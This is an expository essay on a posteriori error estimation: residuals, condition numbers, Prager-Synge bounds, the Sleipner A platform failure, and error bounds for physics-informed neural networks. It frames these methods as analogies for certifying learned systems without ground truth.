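# A Posteriori Error Estimation and Certifying Learned Behavior Without Ground Truth

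## What error and residual mean, and why intended behavior cannot be observed

A posteriori error estimation belongs to numerical analysis, the study of how computers approximate the answers to mathematical problems. Many equations that engineers need to solve have no solution that anyone can write down, so a computer returns an approximation and the user has nothing exact to compare it with. Numerical analysts can often still calculate an upper limit on the error. They put the approximation back into the equation, measure how badly it fits, and multiply the misfit by a constant that depends on the equation. "A posteriori" means that they do this after computing the approximation.

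The same difficulty is worse in machine learning. A trained system answers questions, writes programs or picks actions, and often nobody has the ground truth, meaning the correct answer or behavior to compare its output with. For a system as a whole, the ground truth is its intended behavior, which is what the people responsible for it want it to do on every input, including inputs they have never considered. Nobody can observe intended behavior. A log can record what the system did on the inputs it received, but not what it should have done on them or what it would do on others. How much of the numerical analysts' method carries over depends on details that are easiest to see in a case where the method works.

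### Error, residual and the constant between them

In a system of linear equations $Ax = b$, the table of coefficients $A$ and the right-hand side $b$ are known, and the list of numbers $x$ is unknown. A computer returns an approximation $\hat{x}$. Its error is $e = x - \hat{x}$, the difference between the true answer and the approximation. Its residual is $r = b - A\hat{x}$, the amount by which $A\hat{x}$ differs from $b$.

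The user cares about the error but can't compute it, because its formula contains the unknown $x$. The formula for the residual contains only known quantities. Driscoll and Braun note in *Conditioning of linear systems* that $\hat{x}$ is the exact solution of a different problem, with right-hand side $b - r$. A small residual therefore means that the computer has exactly solved a nearby problem. Most of the difficulty arises because nearby problems may not have nearby solutions.

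Substituting $Ax$ for $b$ in the definition of the residual gives $Ae = r$, which the textbook *Numerical Linear Algebra* calls the "fundamental equation" of the subject. Solving this equation for $e$ takes about as much work as solving the original problem and yields only another approximation, so numerical analysts usually estimate just the size of the error.

Measuring the size of an error requires a norm, a rule that turns an error spread over many components or inputs into one number. Different norms can give very different sizes for the same error. If a system is exactly right on 999 inputs and off by 1 on the 1,000th, its average error is 0.001 and its maximum error is 1.

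Once there is a norm, the bound takes two lines. Since $e = A^{-1}r$,

$$\|e\| \le \|A^{-1}\|\,\|r\|,$$

where $\|A^{-1}\|$ is the largest factor by which the inverse matrix can stretch any vector. This factor is the stability constant: the number by which one multiplies a residual to get an upper bound on the error. (A lower bound exists too, so the residual can trap the error from both sides.) To get relative sizes, note that $\|b\| \le \|A\|\,\|x\|$, and divide:

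$$\frac{\|e\|}{\|x\|} \le \kappa(A)\,\frac{\|r\|}{\|b\|}, \qquad \kappa(A) = \|A\|\,\|A^{-1}\|.$$

The number $\kappa(A)$ is the condition number of the matrix.

All of this assumes a well-posed problem, one with exactly one solution, which changes only a little when the data change a little. If $A$ has no inverse and the equations have a solution, they have infinitely many, so an answer with zero residual can be arbitrarily far from the one you wanted. Driscoll and Braun define the condition number of such a matrix as infinite.

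A bound computed this way from the finished approximation is an a posteriori bound. An a priori bound comes earlier, from properties of the problem and the method, before anyone has computed anything. Chamoin and Legoll (2021), in *A pedagogical review on a posteriori error estimation in Finite Element computations*, show why the earlier kind seldom settles a practical question. The finite element method cuts a body into small pieces and approximates the solution on each piece by a simple polynomial. For a smooth solution $u$, pieces of size at most $h$ and polynomials of degree $p$, the a priori bound has the form

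$$\text{error} \le C\,h^p\,\|u\|.$$

Here the norm of $u$ also measures its derivatives. The formula shows how fast the bound shrinks as the mesh is refined. With $p = 1$, halving the size of the pieces halves the bound. But the right-hand side contains the exact solution, so an engineer cannot compute it for a given mesh. Chamoin and Legoll write that even when it can be estimated, it is usually far above the true error.

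### A bad guess with a tiny residual

The following system appears in the MATLAB documentation hosted as the University of Washington's *Conditioning and Numerical Stability* (2005):

$$0.780\,x_1 + 0.563\,x_2 = 0.217$$
$$0.913\,x_1 + 0.659\,x_2 = 0.254$$

The exact solution is $(1, -1)$, as one can check by subtracting. Now forget it, and consider two guesses.

Substituting $(0.341, -0.087)$ into the first equation gives $0.265980 - 0.048981 = 0.216999$, one millionth short of the target. The second equation gives $0.311333 - 0.057333 = 0.254$, which matches its target exactly. The other guess, $(0.999, -1.001)$, gives $0.215657$ and $0.252428$, which miss the targets in the third decimal place.

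| | (0.341, −0.087) | (0.999, −1.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | (0.000001, 0) | (0.001343, 0.001572) |
| Error | (0.659, −0.913) | (0.001, 0.001) |
| Largest component of the error | 0.913 | 0.001 |
| Upper bound on that component | 1.693 | about 2,661 |

The guess on the left has a residual about 1,600 times smaller than the other's but an error about 900 times larger, so anyone who ranked the two by residual would pick the wrong one.

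Geometrically, each equation is a line in the plane and the solution is the point where the lines cross. These two lines have slopes of −1.385435 and −1.385432. They are so nearly parallel that a point can sit almost on both of them and still be far from the crossing. The algebra gives the same picture in numbers. The determinant of the matrix is $0.514020 - 0.514019 = 0.000001$, and the inverse of a two-by-two matrix has the determinant in its denominator, so

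$$A^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 659{,}000 & -563{,}000 \\ -913{,}000 & 780{,}000 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the norm of a vector is its largest component, the matching norm of a matrix is its largest row sum, ignoring signs. For $A$ that is $0.913 + 0.659 = 1.572$. For the inverse it is $913{,}000 + 780{,}000 = 1{,}693{,}000$. The product, 2,661,396, is the condition number, about 2.7 million. (With ordinary Euclidean length as the norm it is about 2.2 million.)

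The inverse also explains why the ranking flips. It stretches the bad guess's residual, $(0.000001, 0)$, into $(0.659, -0.913)$, which is exactly that guess's error. The good guess has a much bigger residual, but it points in a direction that the inverse shrinks. We can't tell these cases apart by the size of the residual.

Both upper bounds in the table are true, but neither is reassuring. The bound is within a factor of two of the real error for the bad guess, but too large by a factor of 2.7 million for the good one. Certifying an error below 0.001 with this constant would require a residual below about $6 \times 10^{-10}$. Loose bounds like this have misled experts. In *Today's Computational Methods of Linear Algebra*, Forsythe (1966) recalls that von Neumann and Goldstine proved guaranteed bounds for solving linear systems, but that the errors people then observed were perhaps 100 times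 smaller. He adds that the size of the bounds had made the two men needlessly pessimistic about inverting general matrices with more than 15 rows.

A large condition number also means that the solution is sensitive to small changes in the data. The University of Washington page changes the four coefficients by at most 0.002 each, and the solution jumps from $(1, -1)$ to about $(-5, 7.3)$. If the coefficients came from instruments that read to three decimals, $(1, -1)$ was never a well-supported answer. The "bad" guess is also the exact solution for a right-hand side of $(0.216999, 0.254)$, which no such instrument could distinguish from the stated one. That guess is unacceptable to someone who needs the true $x$, but nearly ideal for someone who only needs some $x$ that reproduces $b$. Forsythe thought a numerical analyst should ask whoever brings the problem whether they want a small error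 or a small residual, in which norm, and how small. He remarked that most such people had not considered the question.

### What an unchecked approximation cost

Sleipner A was a gas platform for the North Sea. On 23 August 1991, its builders were lowering the 110-metre-high concrete base into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare it for its deck when a wall failed and water came in faster than the pumps could remove it. The base sank in about 18 minutes and everyone on board got off unhurt, according to Lindberg's *Sleipner A GBS*, a history from the Norwegian Petroleum Museum. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the structure's value at $180 million and the total loss at about $700 million. The design firm had brought in Collins and Vecchio to study why the wall failed.

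The wall bordered a "tricell", a small triangular gap between the platform's cylindrical cells. The gap was open at the top, so it filled with water that pressed outwards on its walls. The designers' finite element analysis badly underestimated the shear (the force that tends to slide one slice of the wall past the next) at the ends of these walls. SINTEF, the Norwegian research organization that advised the investigation, puts the shortfall at 47 percent. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, puts it at about 45 percent. According to Barry's *The Loss of the Sleipner A Platform* (2013), a student paper from Memorial University, part of the cause was that the elements were badly distorted and that analysts fitted the wrong kind of curve when they extended the computed stresses to the edge of the wall.

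The designers could have caught the mistake without knowing the true stresses. The forces inside a wall must balance the water pressing on it, but the usual finite element stresses do so only approximately, and the imbalance is a residual. For this wall, a hand calculation gives the shear exactly, because by symmetry each end carries half the load. The shear is 2.5 newtons in NAFEMS's simplified model with one unit of pressure. Even on the finest mesh, shear values calculated from the finite element stresses on the two sides of the section differed by 0.47 newtons. The Sleipner engineers apparently never did the hand calculation.

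Their software examined several thousand locations under several hundred load cases and flagged the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. But it chose those locations using the same faulty numbers, so it never flagged the ends of the tricell walls. An expensive, formal quality assurance process missed the problem too. The designers had specified the outer walls at 490 millimetres instead of 500, which Collins and colleagues take as a sign of how precise everyone believed the calculations to be.

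The design rules also contributed to the failure by overestimating the strength of the wall. They predicted that it would fail under 120 metres of water, but it failed under about 65. After the accident, a more realistic analysis by the Toronto group gave 62. A perfect bound on the finite element error would have exposed the missing shear but not the error in the strength rule. An a posteriori bound limits the distance between the computed solution and the exact solution of the equation, but it does not show whether the equation describes reinforced concrete. Chamoin and Legoll therefore restrict their review to the error that comes from dividing the problem into pieces. Forsythe wrote that an engineer may know that the model is so rough that rigorous bounds on its solution "would only be ludicrous".

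### Three reasons why ground truth may be missing

For both the linear system and the tricell wall, a correct answer existed, and everyone agreed on what would make an answer correct. This is only sometimes true of learned systems. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, in the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) research agenda, covers the whole range, including tasks where cost, time or expertise limits human evaluation, behavior that people cannot judge efficiently, and tasks "without uniquely verifiable solutions".

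Sometimes the truth can be found, but checking every case is too expensive. A senior programmer could review every program a model writes, and a laboratory could test every compound it proposes, but nobody will pay for that. People can pay to check a sample, and statistics will then support a claim about other inputs drawn in the same way. Much of numerical analysis faces a similar limit, because a finer mesh brings the computed solution closer to the true one but takes more computation. Chamoin and Legoll warn that an error estimate defeats its purpose if it needs too much computation, since solving the problem again on a finer mesh may take less.

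In other cases, people cannot check the truth. A very long argument either contains a fatal gap or doesn't, but the available reviewers may be unable to tell on any realistic budget. More labels from the same reviewers do not help, because the labels contain the reviewers' mistakes. A residual might help if there is some condition that people can check more easily than they can judge the answer. For example, anyone with a calculator can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them, without knowing how to find them.

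Sometimes nobody has defined the truth. AISI gives the example of research advice, where two competent scientists can disagree about which project a student should take up, and no experiment or proof would settle it. There is no equation to put the answer into, so there is no residual, and "error" has no meaning until somebody decides what counts as one. If intended behavior as a whole is like this, there is no target to measure alignment against.

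A single job can involve all of these. When a model carries out a research project, rerunning its experiments is expensive, its supervisors may be unable to find a subtle flaw in its analysis, and there may be no agreed answer to whether the project was worth the effort. It is a serious mistake to treat an undefined truth as one that is merely expensive to obtain. A company that collects ten times as many ratings of research advice will get a more stable average of its raters' opinions, which is useful, but that average will be no closer to a correct answer that nobody has specified.

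### Four questions to ask of any such method

Forsythe distinguished three kinds of answers: those with no statement about their correctness, those with a probabilistic one, and those with a provable bound on the error. Each kind normally takes more work than the one before, and he saw nothing wrong with using the first kind, as long as the user knows which kind it is. Four questions show which kind of answer a method gives when it works without ground truth, whether the method is a proof, a consistency test or a learned reward.

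1. **What condition defines the right answer?** For the linear system, it is the two equations.
2. **What can one compute?** The residual, from the coefficients, the right-hand side and the guess.
3. **What constant turns that quantity into a bound on the error?** The norm of the inverse, 1,693,000 when one measures by the largest component. If nobody knows the constant, the residual is only an error indicator, a number that tends to move with the error but guarantees nothing about its size.
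4. **Which inputs does the bound cover?** One system, with exactly these coefficients. After a change of 0.002 in one of them, the user has to compute the constant again.

At Sleipner, engineers knew the condition that forces must balance, but nobody applied it where it mattered. For learned systems, the difficulty is more often with the constant and coverage, which depend on each other through the norm. Developers typically measure a residual on a finite set of test inputs and report the average. Even with a good constant, that average bounds only the average error on inputs like those tested. A worst-case claim needs either a residual bounded on every input or a further argument that the system's behavior cannot change much between tested inputs.

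## How a computable bound on the error of an equation's solution works

The bound for linear systems carries over to differential equations with almost no change to the algebra. The unknown is now a function on a body or an interval, and whether the bound is computable depends on the choice of norm.

A small equation is enough to show every step:

$$-u''(x) = 1 \quad \text{for } 0 < x < 1, \qquad u(0) = u(1) = 0.$$

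The equation $-u'' = 1$, with $u(0) = u(1) = 0$, describes the sag of a stretched string, fixed at both ends, under a uniform load. The exact solution is $u = x(1-x)/2$, with slope $u' = 1/2 - x$. Suppose we don't know the exact solution and approximate it by $v(x) = 0.12\sin(\pi x)$. This approximation is zero at both ends and sags by 0.12 in the middle, compared with the true 0.125.

A natural norm here is the energy norm, the root-mean-square error in the slope:

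$$\|u - v\|_E = \left(\int_0^1 (u' - v')^2\,dx\right)^{1/2}.$$

The square of the energy error is proportional to the elastic energy the string would store if its displacement were equal to the error. For this $v$, the energy error is 0.0401, about 14 percent of the size of the true slope. The aim is to get close to that number without using $u$.

### The error lies between two multiples of the residual

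Write the equation as $Bu = f$, where $B$ is the operation that turns a shape into the load it would balance (for the string, $Bu = -u''$). As with the linear system, the residual $r = f - Bv$ equals $B(u - v)$, so $u - v = B^{-1}r$. With $\|B\|$ and $\|B^{-1}\|$ again standing for the largest stretching factors,

$$\frac{\|r\|_*}{\|B\|} \;\le\; \|u - v\| \;\le\; \|B^{-1}\|\,\|r\|_*.$$

The star marks the dual norm, a norm for residuals that is explained below. The right-hand inequality is the earlier upper bound, with $\|B^{-1}\|$ as the stability constant. The left-hand inequality means that a large residual cannot occur with a tiny error. The two bounds differ by a factor of $\|B\|\,\|B^{-1}\|$, the condition number. If the condition number is 10, the residual determines the error to within a factor of 10.

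Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban (2025), in *A posteriori certification of PDE approximations with particular application to neural networks*, use this relation to check solutions from commercial software and neural networks whose inner workings the user cannot see. This is possible because the derivation does not depend on how $v$ was produced, whether by a finite element program, a trained network or a guess. The only requirement is that $v$ belong to the class of functions in which the problem is posed. For the string, $v$ has to be continuous, have a slope of finite size and be zero at both ends. If $v$ were 0.001 at one end, the theorem would not apply and the bound would need an extra term.

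Well-posedness guarantees that $\|B^{-1}\|$ is finite but does not determine its value. Sometimes the value follows directly from the data. For steady heat flow through a material, if one measures temperature errors by their gradients, the stability constant is one divided by the lowest conductivity anywhere in the body. An engineer who knows that the conductivity never drops below 0.5 can use 2 as an upper bound. For many other equations, finding a usable constant is a research problem.

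### The dual norm, and why it is hard to compute

The obvious way to measure a residual, averaging the squared misfit over all points, can fail badly. Suppose someone approximates the string by straight segments. The second derivative inside each segment is zero, so the misfit there is $1 - 0 = 1$ at every point, however many segments there are. But if the corners lie on the true curve, the energy error is 0.289 divided by the number of segments, which gives 0.029 with ten segments and 0.003 with a hundred. Adding segments makes the corners smaller, but the average leaves the corners out because $v''$ does not exist there as an ordinary function.

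The remedy is to measure the misfit through its effects. Take a test function $w$, which for the string is a small imagined displacement that leaves the ends in place, and compute

$$R(w) = \int_0^1 w\,dx - \int_0^1 v'w'\,dx.$$

This is the net work that the unbalanced forces would do if the string moved by $w$. It contains only slopes, so it is still defined for functions with corners. It is zero for every $w$ if $v$ balances the load exactly. The dual norm is the largest value of $R(w)/\|w\|_E$ over all test functions $w$, which is the most work the unbalanced forces can do per unit of movement.

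For the string, measured this way, both constants in the two-sided relation equal one. Substituting the true equation gives $R(w) = \int (u' - v')w'\,dx$, and the ratio is largest when $w = u - v$. The dual norm of the residual therefore equals the error, 0.0401. The constant is no longer a difficulty, but finding the maximum is, because $u - v$ is unknown.

The ratio for any particular test function is a lower bound on the error. With $w = \sin(\pi x)$ the ratio is 0.0200, and with $w = \sin(3\pi x)$ it is 0.0318. The best combination of the two gives 0.0376, and including $\sin(5\pi x)$ raises that to 0.0393. No finite list of tests can produce an upper bound by itself, because an untried function might give a larger ratio.

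Ernst and colleagues say of this maximum that its computation "is in general not possible". A standard substitute is to look for a single function, the Riesz representative, whose energy product with every $w$ equals $R(w)$. Finding it means solving another differential equation, and on a computer one has to search a finite-dimensional space of candidates, which again gives a number that is too small. (Ernst and colleagues reduce the cost by transferring the residual from a complicated region to simpler ones inside and around it, where fast solvers are available.)

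When $v$ is smooth, an upper bound on the error is easy to compute. Any function $w$ that is zero at both ends of the unit interval satisfies $\|w\| \le \|w'\|/\pi$, a version of the Poincaré inequality, where the plain norm is the root mean square. It follows that the error is at most the root mean square of the pointwise misfit divided by $\pi$. The proposal's pointwise misfit is $1 - 1.184\sin(\pi x)$, whose root mean square is 0.440, so the error is at most $0.440/\pi = 0.140$. This bound is correct, but it is 3.5 times the true error.

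### The Prager-Synge identity

William Prager and John Synge published a much sharper method in 1947 that needs neither an unknown constant nor a search over test functions. They developed it for elasticity, as Bertrand and Boffi recount in *The Prager-Synge theorem in reconstruction based a posteriori error estimation* (2019).

The true slope of the string meets two conditions. It is the slope of a curve that starts and ends at zero, and it falls at a rate of exactly 1, which balances the load. The slope of the proposal $v$ meets only the first condition. The function $q(x) = 0.51 - x$ falls at a rate of exactly 1, so it balances the load, but a curve that started at zero with slope $q$ would end at 0.01. A function like $q$ is called a trial flux. The name comes from heat problems, where the function represents a flow of heat. In the string, it represents the vertical part of the tension.

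Prager and Synge's identity relates the proposal, the trial flux and the truth:

$$\|q - v'\|^2 = \|u' - v'\|^2 + \|q - u'\|^2.$$

This is Pythagoras's theorem, with the right angle at the true slope. It follows from expanding the square of $(q - u') + (u' - v')$, because the cross term integrates to zero. In that term, $q - u'$ is constant because $q$ and $u'$ both fall at rate 1, and $u' - v'$ integrates to zero because $u$ and $v$ are both zero at the ends. In two or three dimensions $q - u'$ is no longer constant, but integration by parts still removes the cross term.

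The left-hand side contains only things the user has. Integrating by parts turns $\int q\,v'\,dx$ into $\int v\,dx$, and the calculation is

$$\|q - v'\|^2 = \|q\|^2 - 2\int_0^1 v\,dx + \|v'\|^2 = 0.0834333 - 0.1527887 + 0.0710612 \approx 0.001706.$$

The square root is 0.0413. Since the last term of the identity can't be negative, the energy error of $v$ is at most 0.0413. The true error is 0.0401. The bound is larger only because $q$ is off by 0.01 everywhere. Up to rounding, $0.0401^2 + 0.01^2$ equals $0.0413^2$.

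*A posteriori error estimates and adaptivity for locally conservative methods* (2025) points out that the identity gives the combined error of $v$ and $q$ exactly, so that error doesn't need to be estimated. The identity becomes an inequality only for the error of $v$ alone.

The effectivity index is the bound divided by the true error. Here it is $0.0413/0.0401 \approx 1.03$, so the bound overstates the error by 3 percent. The residual bound, which takes little computation, had an index of 3.5. An index below 1 means the supposed bound is false. Computing the index requires the true error, so researchers measure the index on problems with known solutions and have to argue separately that other problems will behave similarly.

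The index also measures how much a poor choice of flux loosens the bound. With $q = 0.6 - x$ the bound is 0.108 and the index is 2.7, while $q = 0.5 - x$ gives the error exactly. Any flux that balances the load gives a true bound, so the user can try several and keep the smallest bound. The best flux for the string is easy to find because the possible fluxes differ only by a constant. In two dimensions, infinitely many fluxes can balance a load in ways that differ by more than a constant, so finding a good one is harder.

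The constant is one because the method compares two estimates of the same energy, as Chouly, Duprez and colleagues show in *A posteriori error estimation for coarse or distorted meshes* (2026). A loaded string settles into the shape with the least potential energy, $\frac{1}{2}\|v'\|^2 - \int v\,dx$. The energy of any proposed shape is therefore an upper bound on the minimum, and any balanced flux gives a lower bound, $-\frac{1}{2}\|q\|^2$. The proposal gives −0.04086 and the trial flux −0.04172, and the true minimum, $-1/24 \approx -0.04167$, lies between them. The square of the error bound is twice the difference between the two estimates. This difference is called the duality gap in optimization, where it is used to decide when a solution is close enough to a minimum.

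For a large engineering problem, one still has to construct the flux. Bertrand and Boffi describe a method by Braess and Schöberl that starts from the finite element solution, solves a small problem on the cells around each mesh vertex, and adds the results together. In Chouly and colleagues' two-dimensional tests, each small problem had at most 43 unknowns. Solving for the flux over the whole mesh at once was simpler to program, but on their finest mesh it took 1.10 seconds, compared with 0.13 seconds for the finite element solution itself.

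A flux made of polynomials can only approximately balance a load that varies in a complicated way, but it is enough for the flux to balance the total load on each cell. The remaining misfit in a cell of diameter $h$ enters the bound multiplied by $h/\pi$, and also by a known factor if the material's stiffness isn't 1. The factor $h/\pi$ is valid for every convex cell, whatever its shape, so the bound still contains no unknown constants.

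### Bounds that accept an imperfect flux

One can relax the balance condition altogether. For any reasonably smooth function $y$,

$$\|u' - v'\| \;\le\; \|y - v'\| + \frac{1}{\pi}\,\|1 + y'\|.$$

The first term measures how far $y$ is from the slope of the proposal, and the second measures how far $y$ is from balancing the load. Expressions of this kind are called functional majorants. They are computable upper bounds on the error that hold for any admissible approximation and any choice of auxiliary field. Setting $y = v'$ removes the first term and gives the easily computed residual bound of 0.140. Setting $y = 0.51 - x$ removes the second term and gives Prager and Synge's 0.0413.

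The choice $y = 0.49 - 0.98x$ lies between these extremes and balances 98 percent of the load. It gives terms of 0.0369 and 0.0064, which total 0.0433. The bound needs the smaller term because 0.0369 alone is less than the true error. Chouly and colleagues found the same on a mesh of 8,192 triangles. The misfit term made up about 2 percent of their estimate, but without it the estimate was 0.054508, just below the true error of 0.054514.

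Because $y$ is free, any method can supply it, even an unreliable one. In *Neural functional a posteriori error estimates*, Fanaskov, Rudikov and Oseledets (2024) train a neural network to produce $y$ and note that a poor prediction only loosens the bound. An error in the constant is much more serious, and their paper contains one. The Poincaré constant on the unit square is $1/(\sqrt{2}\,\pi)$, as one can check with $w = \sin(\pi x_1)\sin(\pi x_2)$, but their formula uses $1/(2\pi)$. Suppose $w$ is the true solution of an equation with constant coefficient 1, and we approximate it by zero with a zero flux. The energy error is 2.22. The correct constant gives a bound of 2.22, but the printed formula gives bounds as low as 1.57. The mistake is easy to fix once someone notices it, but it can't be detected from the computed output.

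### Weighting the residual by its effect on one quantity

Someone designing a concrete wall may care much more about the error in the shear at one end than about the average error. Goal-oriented estimates bound the error in a single number $J(u)$, such as a force, an average temperature or the sag at a particular point. They do this by calculating how strongly the misfit at each place affects that number.

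Let $J(u)$ be the sag at the midpoint of the string. To find the weights, solve a companion equation, the dual problem, in which the load is replaced by the quantity of interest: find $z$ such that $\int w'z'\,dx = J(w)$ for every test function $w$. Choosing $w = u - v$ gives

$$J(u) - J(v) = \int_0^1 (u' - v')\,z'\,dx = R(z).$$

So the error in the chosen number is the residual tested against one particular function, $z$, with no maximum to search for. For the midpoint, $z$ is the shape of an unloaded string pushed at its center by a unit force, a tent of height 1/4. The pointwise misfit of $v$ is 1 at the ends of the string and −0.184 in the middle. The tent is close to zero near the ends, so the large misfit there hardly affects the midpoint. Multiplying the misfit by the tent and integrating gives $0.125 - 0.120 = 0.005$, which is the true error at the midpoint, including its sign.

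The dual problem is rarely so easy to solve, and a computer usually has to approximate $z$ too. Becker and Rannacher's dual weighted residual method uses these approximate weights in the formula. Minakowski and Richter (2021), in *A priori and a posteriori error estimates for the Deep Ritz method*, apply it to solutions from neural networks and find it very accurate, but they say that it is not a guaranteed upper bound. The error in the weights is unknown, and if the approximate weights miss a place where the residual matters, the estimate will omit that place's contribution to the error.

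A guarantee is possible if one also bounds the error in $z$. Finite element solutions have a helpful property here: their residual is zero against every test function in the space used to compute them. One can therefore subtract the computed $z_h$ from $z$ without changing the result, and

$$|J(u) - J(u_h)| \;\le\; \|u - u_h\|_E\,\|z - z_h\|_E.$$

Applying a Prager-Synge bound to each factor gives a computable bound on the error. Chouly and colleagues tried this on the average of $u$ over a small box. With 2,048 triangles the error was 0.0018 and the bound 0.0045, an effectivity index of 2.5. On a mesh of cells stretched 16 to 1, the index rose to 4.7. The product loses the sign of the error and ignores cancellation between different parts of the domain, which can make the bound loose, as it does for the string. The string's proposal $v$ is not a finite element solution, so nothing can be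 subtracted from $z$, and the best bound this argument gives on the midpoint error is $0.0413 \times 0.5 \approx 0.021$, four times the true error.

### Reliability, efficiency and the cost of guessing the constant

For an estimator $\eta$ computed from the finished approximation, numerical analysts ask for two properties:

$$\text{error} \le C_1\,\eta \quad \text{(reliability)}, \qquad \eta \le C_2 \cdot \text{error} \quad \text{(efficiency)}.$$

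An estimator is reliable if a small estimate implies a small error, and efficient if a large estimate implies a large error, usually after allowing for details of the load that are too fine for the mesh. An estimator that always returned a billion would be reliable for most practical purposes, but useless because its value would not depend on the error. Both properties can hold when $C_1$ and $C_2$ are unknown, but a guaranteed bound needs reliability with a known $C_1$.

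*On a posteriori error estimation strategies for elliptic problems* (Vejchodský, 2005) traces the term "a posteriori error estimator" to Ostrowski in 1940. Most of the finite element literature builds on *Error estimates for adaptive finite element computations* (Babuška and Rheinboldt, 1978). That paper's main theorem constructs an estimate from quantities on small parts of the mesh and shows that the upper and lower bounds agree up to constants independent of the mesh and the solution. An earlier technical report by Babuška and Rheinboldt, *A-posteriori error estimates for the finite element method*, derived asymptotic estimates for elements whose size tends to zero.

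Their title mentions adaptive computation, where an unknown constant does little harm. An adaptive program estimates the error in each cell, splits the cells with the largest estimates and solves again. Multiplying every estimate by the same number would not change which cells it splits. But someone deciding whether the final answer is good enough to build from needs to know the constant.

The classical residual estimator adds up the misfit inside each cell and the jump in slope between neighboring cells, with weights that depend on cell size. Its constant depends on the shapes of the cells and grows without limit as they flatten. Engineers usually set it to 1. Chouly and colleagues compared this practice with the guaranteed bound and two other popular estimators, on problems with known solutions. These are their effectivity indices for a smooth solution:

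| Estimator | Regular mesh | One needle-thin cell among 2,048 | All cells stretched 16 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed bound, from a balanced flux | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.40 |
| Residual estimator, constant set to 1 | 5.63 | 5.64 | 10.43 |
| Bank–Weiser | 1.02 | 2.66 | 2.30 |
| Recovery (smoothed slopes) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

With its constant set to 1, the residual estimator overstates the error by a factor of 5 to 10. This is on the safe side, but calibrating the estimator to remove the excess can make it understate the error on other meshes. Dividing by 10.43 gives the exact error on the stretched mesh but only 54 percent of the true error on the regular one. A constant fitted to known cases is reliable only for cases that resemble them in the relevant respects, and the user may not know which respects those are.

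Recovery estimators smooth the computed slopes and treat the difference between the smoothed and original slopes as the error. The version in these tests, the simplest of its kind, underestimated the error in all 32 runs on the unit square. The underestimate was worst where the simulation was least accurate, on a solution with a thin layer of rapid change that the mesh was too coarse to capture. There the estimate was 41 percent of the true error, while the guaranteed bound was 2.4 times the true error.

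The Bank–Weiser estimator, which solves a small problem on each cell, was the sharpest on regular meshes. Its reliability depends on the assumption that a richer approximation would reduce the error by a fixed factor. On an L-shaped region, where the solution changes sharply at the inner corner, the estimate was less than 1 percent below the true error on all four meshes, but the output contained no warning that it was too low.

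With a balanced flux, by contrast, the user can verify the key assumption by comparing the total load and total flux in each cell. In these tests they agreed to within about one part in a billion. The theorem also requires the computed solution to have exactly the right boundary values, and on the L-shaped region they were only approximately right. The bound still held there, but the theorem did not guarantee it, and the cell-by-cell check could not have detected a failure.

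Mesh quality scores cannot replace an error bound. Chouly and colleagues compared six standard measures of cell shape with the local effectivity index and found no correlation stronger than 0.48. For some measures, the sign of the correlation changed with the kind of damaged cell.

They also applied the bound to a problem whose exact solution is unknown, on meshes of a region shaped like the letter A. On the finest mesh, the bound guaranteed that the energy error was at most 10.5 percent of the size of the computed solution. They also used the bounds to compare two mesh-generating programs. One program's mesh of 1,983 cells had a bound of 19.8 percent and the other's mesh of 3,262 cells had a bound of 20.8 percent, so they concluded that the first program was more efficient for this problem. The bounds alone don't justify that conclusion. They show that the first program gave a smaller bound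 with fewer cells, but because the bounds overstate the error by different amounts on different meshes, the solution with the larger bound could still have the smaller error. Ranking the errors would require a lower bound on one solution's error that exceeds the upper bound on the other's.

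## Checking neural networks that solve equations

A physics-informed neural network is trained to satisfy a differential equation. To describe the temperature in a rod, for example, the network takes a position and a time and returns a temperature. A computer can differentiate the network's formula exactly, put the derivatives into the heat equation and measure the misfit. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, usually the average squared misfit at a few thousand sample points plus penalties for wrong values at the ends of the rod and at the starting time.

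Training needs no examples of correct temperatures, so the network learns without ground truth. Certification is unusually advanced for these networks because the residuals, the norms and many of the stability constants come from numerical analysis. Engineers like the networks because they need no mesh, which helps with awkward shapes, and because one network can cover a whole family of loads or geometries.

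### A training loss of zero with the wrong answer

The loaded string from the previous section, $-u'' = 1$ with both ends fixed, shows how little the training loss guarantees. Suppose the sample points are 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and training produces

$$v(x) = \frac{\cos(200\pi x) - 1}{(200\pi)^2}.$$

This function is zero at both ends, and $-v'' = \cos(200\pi x)$ equals 1 at every sample point, so the training loss is exactly zero. But $v$ stays within about five millionths of zero, while the true string sags by 0.125.

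The misfit rises to 2 between the sample points, so a few new random points would expose this particular function. But for any list of points fixed in advance, some other function fits the equation at every listed point and is still wrong elsewhere. Anwer, Chenaud and colleagues (2026) prove this for a general equation in *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks*. For any interior point not on the list, there is a smooth bump of height 1 at that point for which every value and derivative that enters the loss is zero at the listed points. Adding a multiple of the bump can change the answer at the chosen point by any amount without changing the loss. They acknowledge that a given network may be unable to form such a bump, so the theorem does not predict that trained networks will go wrong in this way, but it does rule out proving accuracy from the samples alone.

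Denser sampling does not help if the loss measures the misfit in an unsuitable norm. A network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, produces an output made of straight pieces. As with the string approximated by segments, the average misfit leaves out the corners. A string that carries no load is flat, but the network can output a tent of any height and still have an average misfit of zero.

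With smoother units, the pointwise misfit does bound the energy error, but the bound is too large when the error oscillates rapidly. If the error in the string has the shape $\sin(k\pi x)$, this bound is $k$ times the true energy error. Ernst and colleagues warn that controlling the average squared misfit is generally not equivalent to controlling the error in the problem's natural norm, especially on complicated regions.

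Some methods instead measure the residual against a finite set of test functions, which gives only a lower bound on the error. Führer and Rojas (2025), in *A Posteriori Analysis of Neural Network Approximations of Partial Differential Equations*, cite earlier experiments in which such a loss went to zero while the true error stopped decreasing. They add a second term to account for what the test functions miss. Together, the two terms bound the error from above, up to a constant that their general theory does not specify.

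### How much smoothness a guarantee needs

*Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2026) examines which conditions, together with a small residual, guarantee a small error. Its first example is the equation $f(x) = 0$ on the interval from 0 to 1. For each $n$, the paper constructs a function that is zero at sample points spaced $1/n$ apart and rises to 1 between them. The training error is therefore zero for every $n$, while the largest error stays at 1.

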